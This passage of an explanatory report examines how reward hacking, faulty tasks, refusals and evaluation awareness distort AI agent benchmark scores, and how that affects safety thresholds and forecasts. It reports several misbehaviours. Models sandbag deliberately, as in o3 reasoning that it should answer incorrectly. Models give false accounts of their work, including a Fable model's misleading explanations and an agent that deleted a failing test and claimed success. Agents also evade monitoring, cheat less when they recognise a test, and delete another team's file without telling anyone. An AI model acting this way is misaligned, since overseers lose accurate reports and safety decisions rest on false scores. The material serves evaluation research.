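Cheating may have improved an agent's chances by much more than a fifth, because agents may have cheated mainly on puzzles they were about to fail. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against making causal claims without an experiment. Rerunning the puzzles with the shortcut blocked is one such experiment.

### Audits that raised scores

Kirgis and colleagues applied their principles to the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. They studied 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured the share of tasks at which an agent succeeds in all five attempts, which matters to a business that needs consistent service. The average was 20.8%.

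The researchers looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. They used these tasks to write a rubric, had two AI judges apply it, and checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the answer key contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket that met none of the conditions for cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had errors in the database, tools or grading, including an upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

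Without the faulty tasks, the average rose to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues describe the original result as under-elicited by nearly 50%, meaning that it was nearly 50% lower than the corrected one:

(40.0 − 20.8)/40.0 = 0.48

The same change is a rise of 19.2 percentage points, or 92% of the original score.

Nearly all of the increase came from reducing the number of tasks. An average of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is 10, so the agents had averaged less than half a task on the 25 that the researchers removed. That would be expected if those tasks were impossible, but the audit's design also meant that it could only raise the score. The judges examined failed runs, and their rubric required them to stop if a run had passed. They would not have caught the opposite fault, which Zhu and colleagues found in the same benchmark: a program that did nothing could pass some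 tasks. The 40.0% also describes only the 25 remaining tasks. It would apply to all 50 only if the faulty ones, once repaired, were about as difficult as the rest.

The same transcripts gave a reason to trust some agents less. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, so a company choosing between them by score would have missed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

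Kirgis and colleagues also cite two cases where only the scoring was at fault. A bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. They don't say whether this figure refers to a pass rate or a time horizon, or whether it is a relative change, so it can't be compared with the τ-Bench figure. On CORE-Bench, overly strict grading of numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. If that means percentage points, it accounts for about a third of the 53-point rise that Anthropic reported after all its corrections.

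Broken or missing tools can also make an agent seem less capable than it is. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds software for analysing transcripts, raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing Python packages that the scaffold lacked. In many agent tests, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks. Some of those agents would have failed anyway, so the evaluator has to repair the tools and rerun the tasks to find out how much the errors lowered the score.

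Models sometimes refuse a task. AISI found "hard" refusals, in which a model abruptly ended a cybersecurity test, and "soft" refusals, in which it stopped engaging without explanation. Outcome-only scoring counts both as failures, as if the model had tried everything it knew. Soft refusals are especially easy to mistake for inability.

A model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In a test by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and concluded that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". In another run it considered underperforming but answered honestly, so its result was unaffected. Blocking shortcuts does not help against sandbagging, because the model isn't using one. The evidence in both runs was the model's written reasoning, and a model that sandbagged without writing about it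 could look like one that did not know the answer.

### Auditing the tasks with AI

Auditors can check tasks for faults before any agent attempts them. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 examine 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the model read the instructions, the test environment and the grading rules. It labelled issues major if they made the task unsolvable and minor if someone with enough expertise could work around them.

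The model found at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major issues affected 13.2% of mathematics tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks, but 41.5% of medical tasks and 42.2% of safety and alignment tasks. Safety benchmarks often rely on AI judges or long marking schemes, and more than half of their issues were in the evaluation. Mathematics tasks usually have a single answer that a program can check, and most of their issues were in the wording of the question.

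Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major issues, and 91% at least in part. If the 73% rate held everywhere, about 19% of tasks would have a real major issue. This estimate is rough, because the sample came from 12 prominent benchmarks and the auditor also missed some faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, had independently repaired 21 faults. The automated audit matched 14 of them fully and three in part.

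In a second version of the audit, the model also read transcripts of agents attempting the tasks. This version found more major problems, but an auditor that sees an agent fail may keep looking until it finds something wrong with the task, so it might just be flagging hard tasks. Wang and colleagues report a statistical test indicating that agents' failures did not drive the additional findings. It is also somewhat reassuring that the first version, which had no access to the agents' results, flagged on average 53% of the major problems that the second version found.

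Agents should fail tasks that are truly unsolvable, so some association between flags and failure is unavoidable. Even an auditor that never sees the results could mistake a difficult task for an underspecified one. Repairing the task and retesting the agents would show whether it was underspecified, as it did for the SWE-Bench Pro task that every agent failed until an engineer added a missing instruction.

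Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. When Wang and colleagues removed tasks with major or minor issues from five benchmarks, scores rose by an average of 10.5%. They report that some rankings changed. They also take the score increases as a sign that faulty tasks distort rankings, but an average increase is weak evidence of this, because the order would stay the same if every model gained the same amount.

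Removing faulty tasks can change rankings when models have passed different numbers of them. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks and model B passes 58. An audit then flags 20 tasks as unsolvable, of which A had passed eight and B two. On the remaining 80 tasks, A passes 52 (65%) and B passes 56 (70%), so B moves ahead. A's eight passes on the flagged tasks also need an explanation. Either the auditor was wrong about those tasks or A found a way to pass without solving them.

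*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws from past cases of reward hacking and turns them into a checklist for benchmark designers. Their system, BenchJack, automatically searches a benchmark for ways to pass without doing the task, so that designers can fix them before anyone relies on the scores.

### What auditors miss or misjudge

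Careful auditors can disagree about the same tasks. A team at Amazon had also audited the airline section of τ-Bench, and Kirgis and colleagues learned of this only after finishing their own analysis. They compared their 25 faulty tasks with the Amazon team's list and with those of their two AI judges:

| Auditor | Tasks flagged | Also flagged by Kirgis and colleagues | Not flagged by Kirgis and colleagues |
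|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

The two human teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, counting those that neither flagged. They would have agreed on about 25 if each had flagged its tasks at random. The AI judges flagged nearly every task that Kirgis and colleagues did, but also many that those researchers considered sound. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have discarded 35 tasks and kept 15, too few to compare models with any precision. The judges still helped narrow down which tasks people had to check.

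A model's own statements are poor evidence of whether it cheated. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some said the action was allowed, which may have been an honest misunderstanding. The reasoning that models wrote while working was also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7, which controls how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classed as cheating. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

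An auditor who reads only the reasoning will therefore miss cheating that the model does not mention. Even when a model gives a reason, that reason may not have caused the action. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* examines cases in which models only appear to finish a task, for instance by writing the expected test results into their code. The post points out that the model may be following a crude habit or making a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted. Distinguishing between these causes requires an experiment like the one by Højmark and colleagues.

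False reports can also mislead human reviewers. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) describes reviewing runs that an automated grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first suspected a bug in the grader. On closer inspection, peralice found that the code contained different numbers from those the model had reported, and that the difference changed what the solution did. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have cleared those runs.

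Auditors also tend to look harder at results that surprise them. Poolside discovered its leaked repairs because a score had jumped over a weekend, and OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model kept failing. This finds faults efficiently but can distort comparisons. Suppose two models each have 100 passes, and 20% of each model's passes are shortcuts. An auditor suspicious of the first model reads 50 of its passes and finds 10 shortcuts, then reads 10 of the second model's passes and finds 2. Subtracting the confirmed shortcuts leaves the first model with 90 passes and the second with 98, although each has 80 passes without shortcuts.

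To avoid this, an auditor can read random samples of every model's passes and failures. Hiding the results from the auditor also helps. Cursor's AI auditor, for example, read transcripts without knowing which runs had passed. Targeted searches remain useful for finding new kinds of shortcut, but their counts should not go into an estimate of how common shortcuts are.

### Models that recognise a test

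Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Even if a transcript is complete and the auditor labels it perfectly, the run may therefore misrepresent how the model behaves elsewhere.

In November 2026, peralice tested this with a honeypot, an environment that contains a deliberately tempting shortcut. Two versions of Claude Fable attempted the task with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

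The 27-point drop is strong evidence that the added line affected Fable 5.2 in this environment, but the reason is less certain. The line mentioned behaviour, so it may have acted as a hint that someone would check the model's conduct, or as a reminder to follow the rules. Testing other sentences, such as one that mentioned a benchmark but not behaviour, would help distinguish these explanations. peralice used a single environment, did the work in a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

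The 34% may understate how often the model would cheat if it thought nobody was testing it, because even without the line it could have recognised the honeypot in some runs. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 that had exploitable flaws. The model did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured, and tuned its solution to the test data. This is only one task, but the result fits the view that Fable 5.2 has become better at spotting artificial traps without becoming equally honest everywhere.

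Other evidence suggests that models usually behave better when they recognise that they are being evaluated. *AutoHoney*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes honeypots placed in four real codebases. The researchers gave models goals that conflicted with the task, to see whether they would secretly pursue them. Recognising the test typically suppressed this behaviour, but some models that recognised it still pursued the conflicting goals.

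Anthropic measures how often its models recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from an automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity found that it treated the situation as a test, and a judge concluded that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without one, nobody can use the 43% to correct the audit's results.

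A change like Fable 5.2's could make a test of ability more accurate. If a notice about testing stops a model from taking shortcuts, its pass rate will be closer to its solve rate. The same notice would make a test of honesty misleading, because people do not normally include one when they use the model for ordinary work.

### What a low cheating rate shows

Some evaluators publish cheating rates as standalone results. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker whose reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had rates of 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%.

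The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, so models differ greatly in how often they take shortcuts in the same scenarios, and a capable model need not take them often. Smaller differences are less reliable. The interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

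A model that rarely cheats in one set of scenarios may cheat more often in another. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs on an unfinished benchmark that peralice is helping to develop, more than seven times its rate on Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 had tied with Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test but averaged about 10% on the unfinished benchmark. The two tests contain different temptations and may define cheating differently. Fable 5.2's response to the added line is also a reason to think that some rates may be low partly because models recognized the test.

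Gray Swan's misconduct rates can't be used to correct a benchmark score, because they come from scenarios designed to tempt the model. Some of the misconduct is also unrelated to passing a test. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report it.

Transcripts from ordinary work avoid some of these problems, because the model is doing a real task for a real user. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) audits 8,600 such coding sessions, some from a public dataset and others from Transluce's own use of coding agents. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's,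 because most ordinary sessions offer fewer obvious opportunities to cheat than a honeypot does. They are better evidence of how often users will encounter such behaviour, at least with the agents and kinds of work in the sample.

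## What inflated scores do to dangerous-capability thresholds

The developers of the leading models have published safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer uses such a policy to name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, say when it will test for them, and tie the results to decisions about development and release. Shortcuts that inflate the score on such a test may lead the developer to restrict a model because of an ability it lacks. If an evaluator lowers the score too much to correct for this, the developer may release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

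### How a test result becomes a decision

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two levels of danger, High and Critical. METR still applied this version when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model is High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model is Critical in self-improvement if it is capable of "fully automated AI R&D", and OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

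The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes a level that a model reaches when its use results in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a similar threshold, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes the two conditions for this threshold in the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

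None of these definitions includes a pass rate, so each developer must choose tests and decide what score should count as a warning. OpenAI sets scores in advance on automated tests, and an internal safety group investigates when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should reach some time before it becomes dangerous. Further investigation may catch an inflated score but is less likely to catch one that is too low, because nobody has a reason to investigate a low score.

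### Two errors and a worked decision

Uncorrected shortcuts raise scores, so they mainly cause false alarms, in which a developer applies safeguards because of an ability the model lacks. The opposite error is false reassurance, in which a developer leaves out safeguards although the model has the ability. This can result from faulty graders, missing tools, refusals, deliberate underperformance, or an audit that counts every task on which the model cheated as one it could not do.

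Suppose the invented test of 100 tasks is a hacking test, and a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards for any model that can solve at least half of it. The model's pass rate of 60% is above the threshold, but it looked up the answers to 24 of the tasks it passed, so its solve rate is only 36%.

The number of tasks the model could solve unaided lies somewhere between 36 and 60. To rule the ability out, the developer has to show that the model would fall short of 50 even if it could have solved every task on which it cheated, which calls for the generous count, the pass rate. To show that the ability is present, the developer has to show that the model would reach 50 even if it could have solved none of those tasks, which calls for the strict count, the solve rate. The model in the example meets neither standard:

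| Pass rate | Solve rate | Conclusion with a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 30% | Ability ruled out, if nothing else lowered the score |
| 60% | 36% | Undecided |
| 75% | 55% | Ability present |

The decision depends on whether the model can solve at least 14 of the 24 tasks whose answers it looked up, so the developer could block the lookups and rerun only those tasks. The full rerun in the earlier calculation gave 50 passes, exactly the threshold, and chance could have moved that result by nine tasks either way. The developer still cannot rule out the ability, and should apply the safeguards until it has a better test.

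The pass rate counts shortcuts as successes, but it can still understate what a model can do. If the grader wrongly rejected the first-row model's correct solutions to six tasks, that model may be able to solve 51. Ruling out an ability therefore also requires allowing for tasks on which the grader was wrong, the tools failed or the model refused.

How much doubt justifies safeguards depends on the cost of each error. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, B the cost of false reassurance, and p the probability that the model has the ability. Safeguards are worth applying when pB is greater than (1 − p)A, which means when

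p > A/(A + B)

If false reassurance is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the probability that the model's true capability is above the threshold exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. When a rerun scores right at the threshold, that probability is closer to one half.

### Objections to the generous count

Once models pass nearly every task on a test, the generous count cannot rule anything out, and every new model looks dangerous. If shortcuts produced the high scores, rerunning the test with the shortcuts blocked will lower them and make the test useful again. But models may also saturate a test without shortcuts, as Claude Opus 5 apparently did when it passed 99.4% of the repaired SWE-Bench Pro without web access. The developer then has to ask whether the tested ability is enough to cause harm. A test meant to rule out danger should measure an ability that an attacker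 needs, so that a model's failure is reassuring. Passing such a test does little to prove that a model is dangerous, whichever count the developer uses, because the attacker may need many other abilities as well.

Without informative tests, developers have to rely on weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supported its case partly with a survey of how staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

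Needless alarms also do harm. With OpenAI's default filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on ExploitGym, but filters that strict could also hinder people who test software for legitimate reasons. If a developer raises too many alarms, people may ignore a justified one. These harms make A larger in the formula. If a false alarm does five times as much harm as before, the probability that justifies safeguards rises from about 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, the developer would be acting on abilities that the model probably lacks.

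Developers can protect their credibility by claiming only what they know. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against biological and similar weapons. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that requires them, but could no longer clearly rule this out. A later finding that the model fell short of the threshold would not have contradicted that statement.

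A third objection is that attackers may be able to use the same shortcuts. An agent that looks up a published exploit for an old vulnerability could do the same for a criminal, so the pass rate is not inflated as a measure of that use. But the criminal might have found the exploit without the agent. Some tests account for this by measuring what the model adds. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of novices who simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. If both groups can look up the same material, it raises both results, and the difference between them shows the model's contribution. Other shortcuts, such as a flag left in a configuration file, exist only in the test. Using them is not evidence of what an attacker could do, unless the agent had to break into something to reach them, as in the Hugging Face incident.

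### METR's judgement on GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had to judge Sol against OpenAI's Critical threshold without a usable measurement, because its estimates of Sol's time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270. The lowest estimate used a strict count, so it could not rule out the ability to fully automate AI research, and the highest was too unreliable to use. METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the threshold, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

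This conclusion was probably right. Full automation is a very demanding standard, and rough evidence can be enough to show that a model is far below it. Shortcuts may also have inflated the other scores, but that would have made Sol look more capable, so its failure to stand out is still informative. It would not be informative if the benchmarks were saturated, because then even a much better model could not have stood out.

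The trend is weaker evidence. It is a sensible starting point because models seldom jump far ahead of it, but evaluators test a model before release partly to find the rare exception. Comparing Sol with other leading models helps only if those models are known to be safe. If evaluators compared each model only with the one before it, models could cross the threshold through a series of small improvements without anyone noticing. Such reasoning can therefore justify a conclusion about a distant threshold but not a close one.

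The evaluation was also not fully independent. OpenAI supplied the additional scores, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR took some comfort from the fact that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's undesirable behaviour, including cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably notice more serious forms too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The first inference is fairly weak, because catching open cheating is little evidence that OpenAI would catch behaviour a model tries to hide, and the incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence.

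### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's acceleration threshold is harder to apply than OpenAI's Critical one because recent estimates are so close to it. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR had access to the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

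An estimate of 1.97 leaves open whether progress has doubled, so the public statement was more reassuring than the evidence allowed. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold Anthropic then used.

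METR's staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were a factor of 1.3 or 3.

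This judgement rests partly on the slope of AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

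Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already met it. The policy's second condition supports Cotra's view, since AI only has to be a plausible cause. It is less clear whether Anthropic meets the first condition. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below two, and METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own earlier record, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, the estimate is too high.

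A small error in the slope also produces a larger error in the implied amount of effective labour. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress would require software improvements to come two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the labour multiplier is the square of the software multiplier, so this would require four to nine times as much effective labour. If software improvements were coming only 1.5 times as fast, the labour multiplier would be 2.25.

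### Whether shortcuts could steepen the slope

A capability index could rise faster if models increasingly use shortcuts. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a guide to the method, explains that the index places models and benchmarks on one scale by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. In a simple statistical model of this kind, equal increases in ability multiply the odds of success (passes divided by failures) by the same factor.

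Suppose a model's ability grows steadily, so that its odds on one benchmark double each year. If shortcuts appear in the second year and keep spreading, the reported odds can quadruple each year from then on:

| Year | Closed-environment rate | Odds | Reported pass rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.5 | 33% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 2 | 80% | 4 |
| 3 | 80% | 4 | 94% | 16 |

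The index would then rise twice as fast after year 1, although real progress had not changed. For this to happen, shortcuts would have to supply passes on 40% of the tasks the model would otherwise fail in year 2, and 71% in year 3. If shortcuts instead stopped spreading after year 2, and the odds of passing stayed at double what they would be without shortcuts, the reported rate in year 3 would be 89% and the slope would return to normal. A one-time spread of shortcuts therefore makes the index jump, but the slope stays higher only if shortcuts keep spreading.

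Audits have found inflation of this size. In Cursor's test, retrieving published repairs raised the score of Claude Opus 4.8 Max from 73.0% to 87.1%, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, blocking retrieval removed more than half of that model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, so shortcuts accounted for most of the apparent progress on that benchmark between two models released during the period METR studied. But the later Claude Opus 5 seldom contacted code-hosting sites even when it could, so the audits do not show that inflation is rising steadily.

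Shortcuts are unlikely to explain the whole slope of the index. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, puts the recent rate at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the change. To account for the difference, shortcuts would have had to add about 14 points in a year across most of the benchmarks. For comparison, The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the same index puts o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, 15.5 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's index also includes internal benchmarks, for which agents cannot find published solutions, though they could still exploit a weak grader.

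METR said that overfitting may have raised its estimate, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Overfitting means training a model so closely to certain tests that its scores rise more than its ability.

A single jump could also fit the data better than a steady acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The unreleased models that METR added make this less plausible, because their results continue the steep rise. dprkay fitted a jump and a change of slope together and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times with a ten-week delay before the change. Those fits are consistent with real acceleration, but below the factor of two in Anthropic's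 policy.

Another explanation is that the acceleration is real but AI agents didn't cause it. Commenting on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody attributed that doubling to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's doubling may be the same improvement a year later. Epoch AI likewise found that reasoning models brought a jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. If so, Anthropic would not meet the second condition of its threshold even if it met the first.

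Evidence from outside the benchmarks could help settle the matter, but most of the public evidence is weak. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but METR gave these estimates little weight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring as a major cause of the acceleration.

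METR also examined data on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. An agent cannot inflate these data by looking up answers during a test. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot tell how far the pretraining data supported the conclusion. They have good reason to doubt the exact figure of 1.9, but much less reason to dismiss the acceleration as a product of shortcuts.

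### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure that avoids most shortcuts. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that assigns a probability of one half to each correct next piece of text has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction.

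OpenAI calculates the loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The model has no tools and no tests to tamper with, and it cannot find the code online. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

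Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's figures:

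| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. A limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o1. The index is built from benchmarks, so it could overstate the difference, but few people doubt that o1 was much better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming.

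Evidence from a longer period supports Kaplan's point. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A developer watching only the loss would have concluded that its models had barely improved. Relying on loss therefore tends to cause false reassurance, rather than the false alarms that tend to come from benchmarks inflated by shortcuts.

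Kaplan also argues that developers could change the number by how they set up training or format the test. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' curves fall but not the loss values. According to the same blog, a change in how a model divides text into fragments may have distorted part of OpenAI's curve.

Kaplan expects that a limit on loss would also lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Experiments by Højmark and colleagues give some support to this worry, because the models they studied followed the grader's preferences more strongly as reinforcement learning went on. A limit meant to avoid the problems of benchmarks could then produce models that are more likely to take shortcuts on benchmarks.

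In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved on the Epoch Capabilities Index 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies to them, especially because companies under a cap would work harder on everything it left out.

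Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer could treat a limit as crossed when any one of them reaches a warning level. This would help catch dangers that loss misses, but a single inflated benchmark could also trigger the limit, so the developer would still have to audit its tests. Someone outside the company would need to check the results too. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of OpenAI's two essays on limits mentions outside checks, while Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators working inside the companies.

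## What inflated scores do to forecasts

A developer choosing safeguards needs to know what a model can do now, while a forecaster also needs to know how fast models are improving. Inflated scores can distort estimates of both current ability (a level error) and the pace of improvement (a slope error). Slope errors usually harm forecasts more because their effect grows as forecasts extend further ahead.

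### Level errors and slope errors

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so forecasters can count progress on them in doublings. Let H(t) be the true horizon of the best model at time t and M(t) the measured one. Then

log₂ M(t) = log₂ H(t) + b(t)

where b(t) is the bias in doublings. If b is 1, the measured horizon is twice the true one, and if b is −1, it is half.

A constant bias leaves the slope unchanged and shifts every date by the same amount. If the true horizon doubles every four months and b is always 1, models appear to reach each milestone four months before they do.

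A growing bias makes progress look faster. Suppose the true horizon still doubles every four months, or three times a year, but over one year shortcuts add 1.19 doublings of new bias. The measured doubling time is then

12/(3 + 1.19) = 2.9 months

If both horizons were five hours at the start of that year, by the end of it the true horizon is 40 hours and the measured one is 91. A forecaster who extends the measured trend from there will expect a horizon of 167 hours, about a working month, in 2.5 months, but it will take 8.2. They will expect a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, in 12.8 months, but it will take 22.6, so the error grows from less than six months to almost ten.

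A bias can also fall over time, which hides progress. METR's rule of counting cheating as failure can do this if newer models cheat more, because it then lowers their scores more than those of older models. Under this rule, GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours in June 2026, slightly less than the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Had the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would have grown from 12 hours to about 26 between those releases. The intervals around both figures are far too wide to show that progress had stopped, but a trend line fitted through such points will be too flat. Cheating that METR's reviewers miss has the opposite effect, so the direction of the overall bias is uncertain.

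### Scoring disputes in calendar time

Multiplying a gap in doublings by the doubling time turns an argument about scoring into months. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9. The gap between Sol's shortest and longest estimates, 11.3 hours and more than 270, is at least

log₂(270/11.3) = 4.6 doublings

or about 16 months of progress. The same calculation works for other choices that METR has had to make:

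| Scoring choice | Gap in doublings | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 2.1 to 4.9 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
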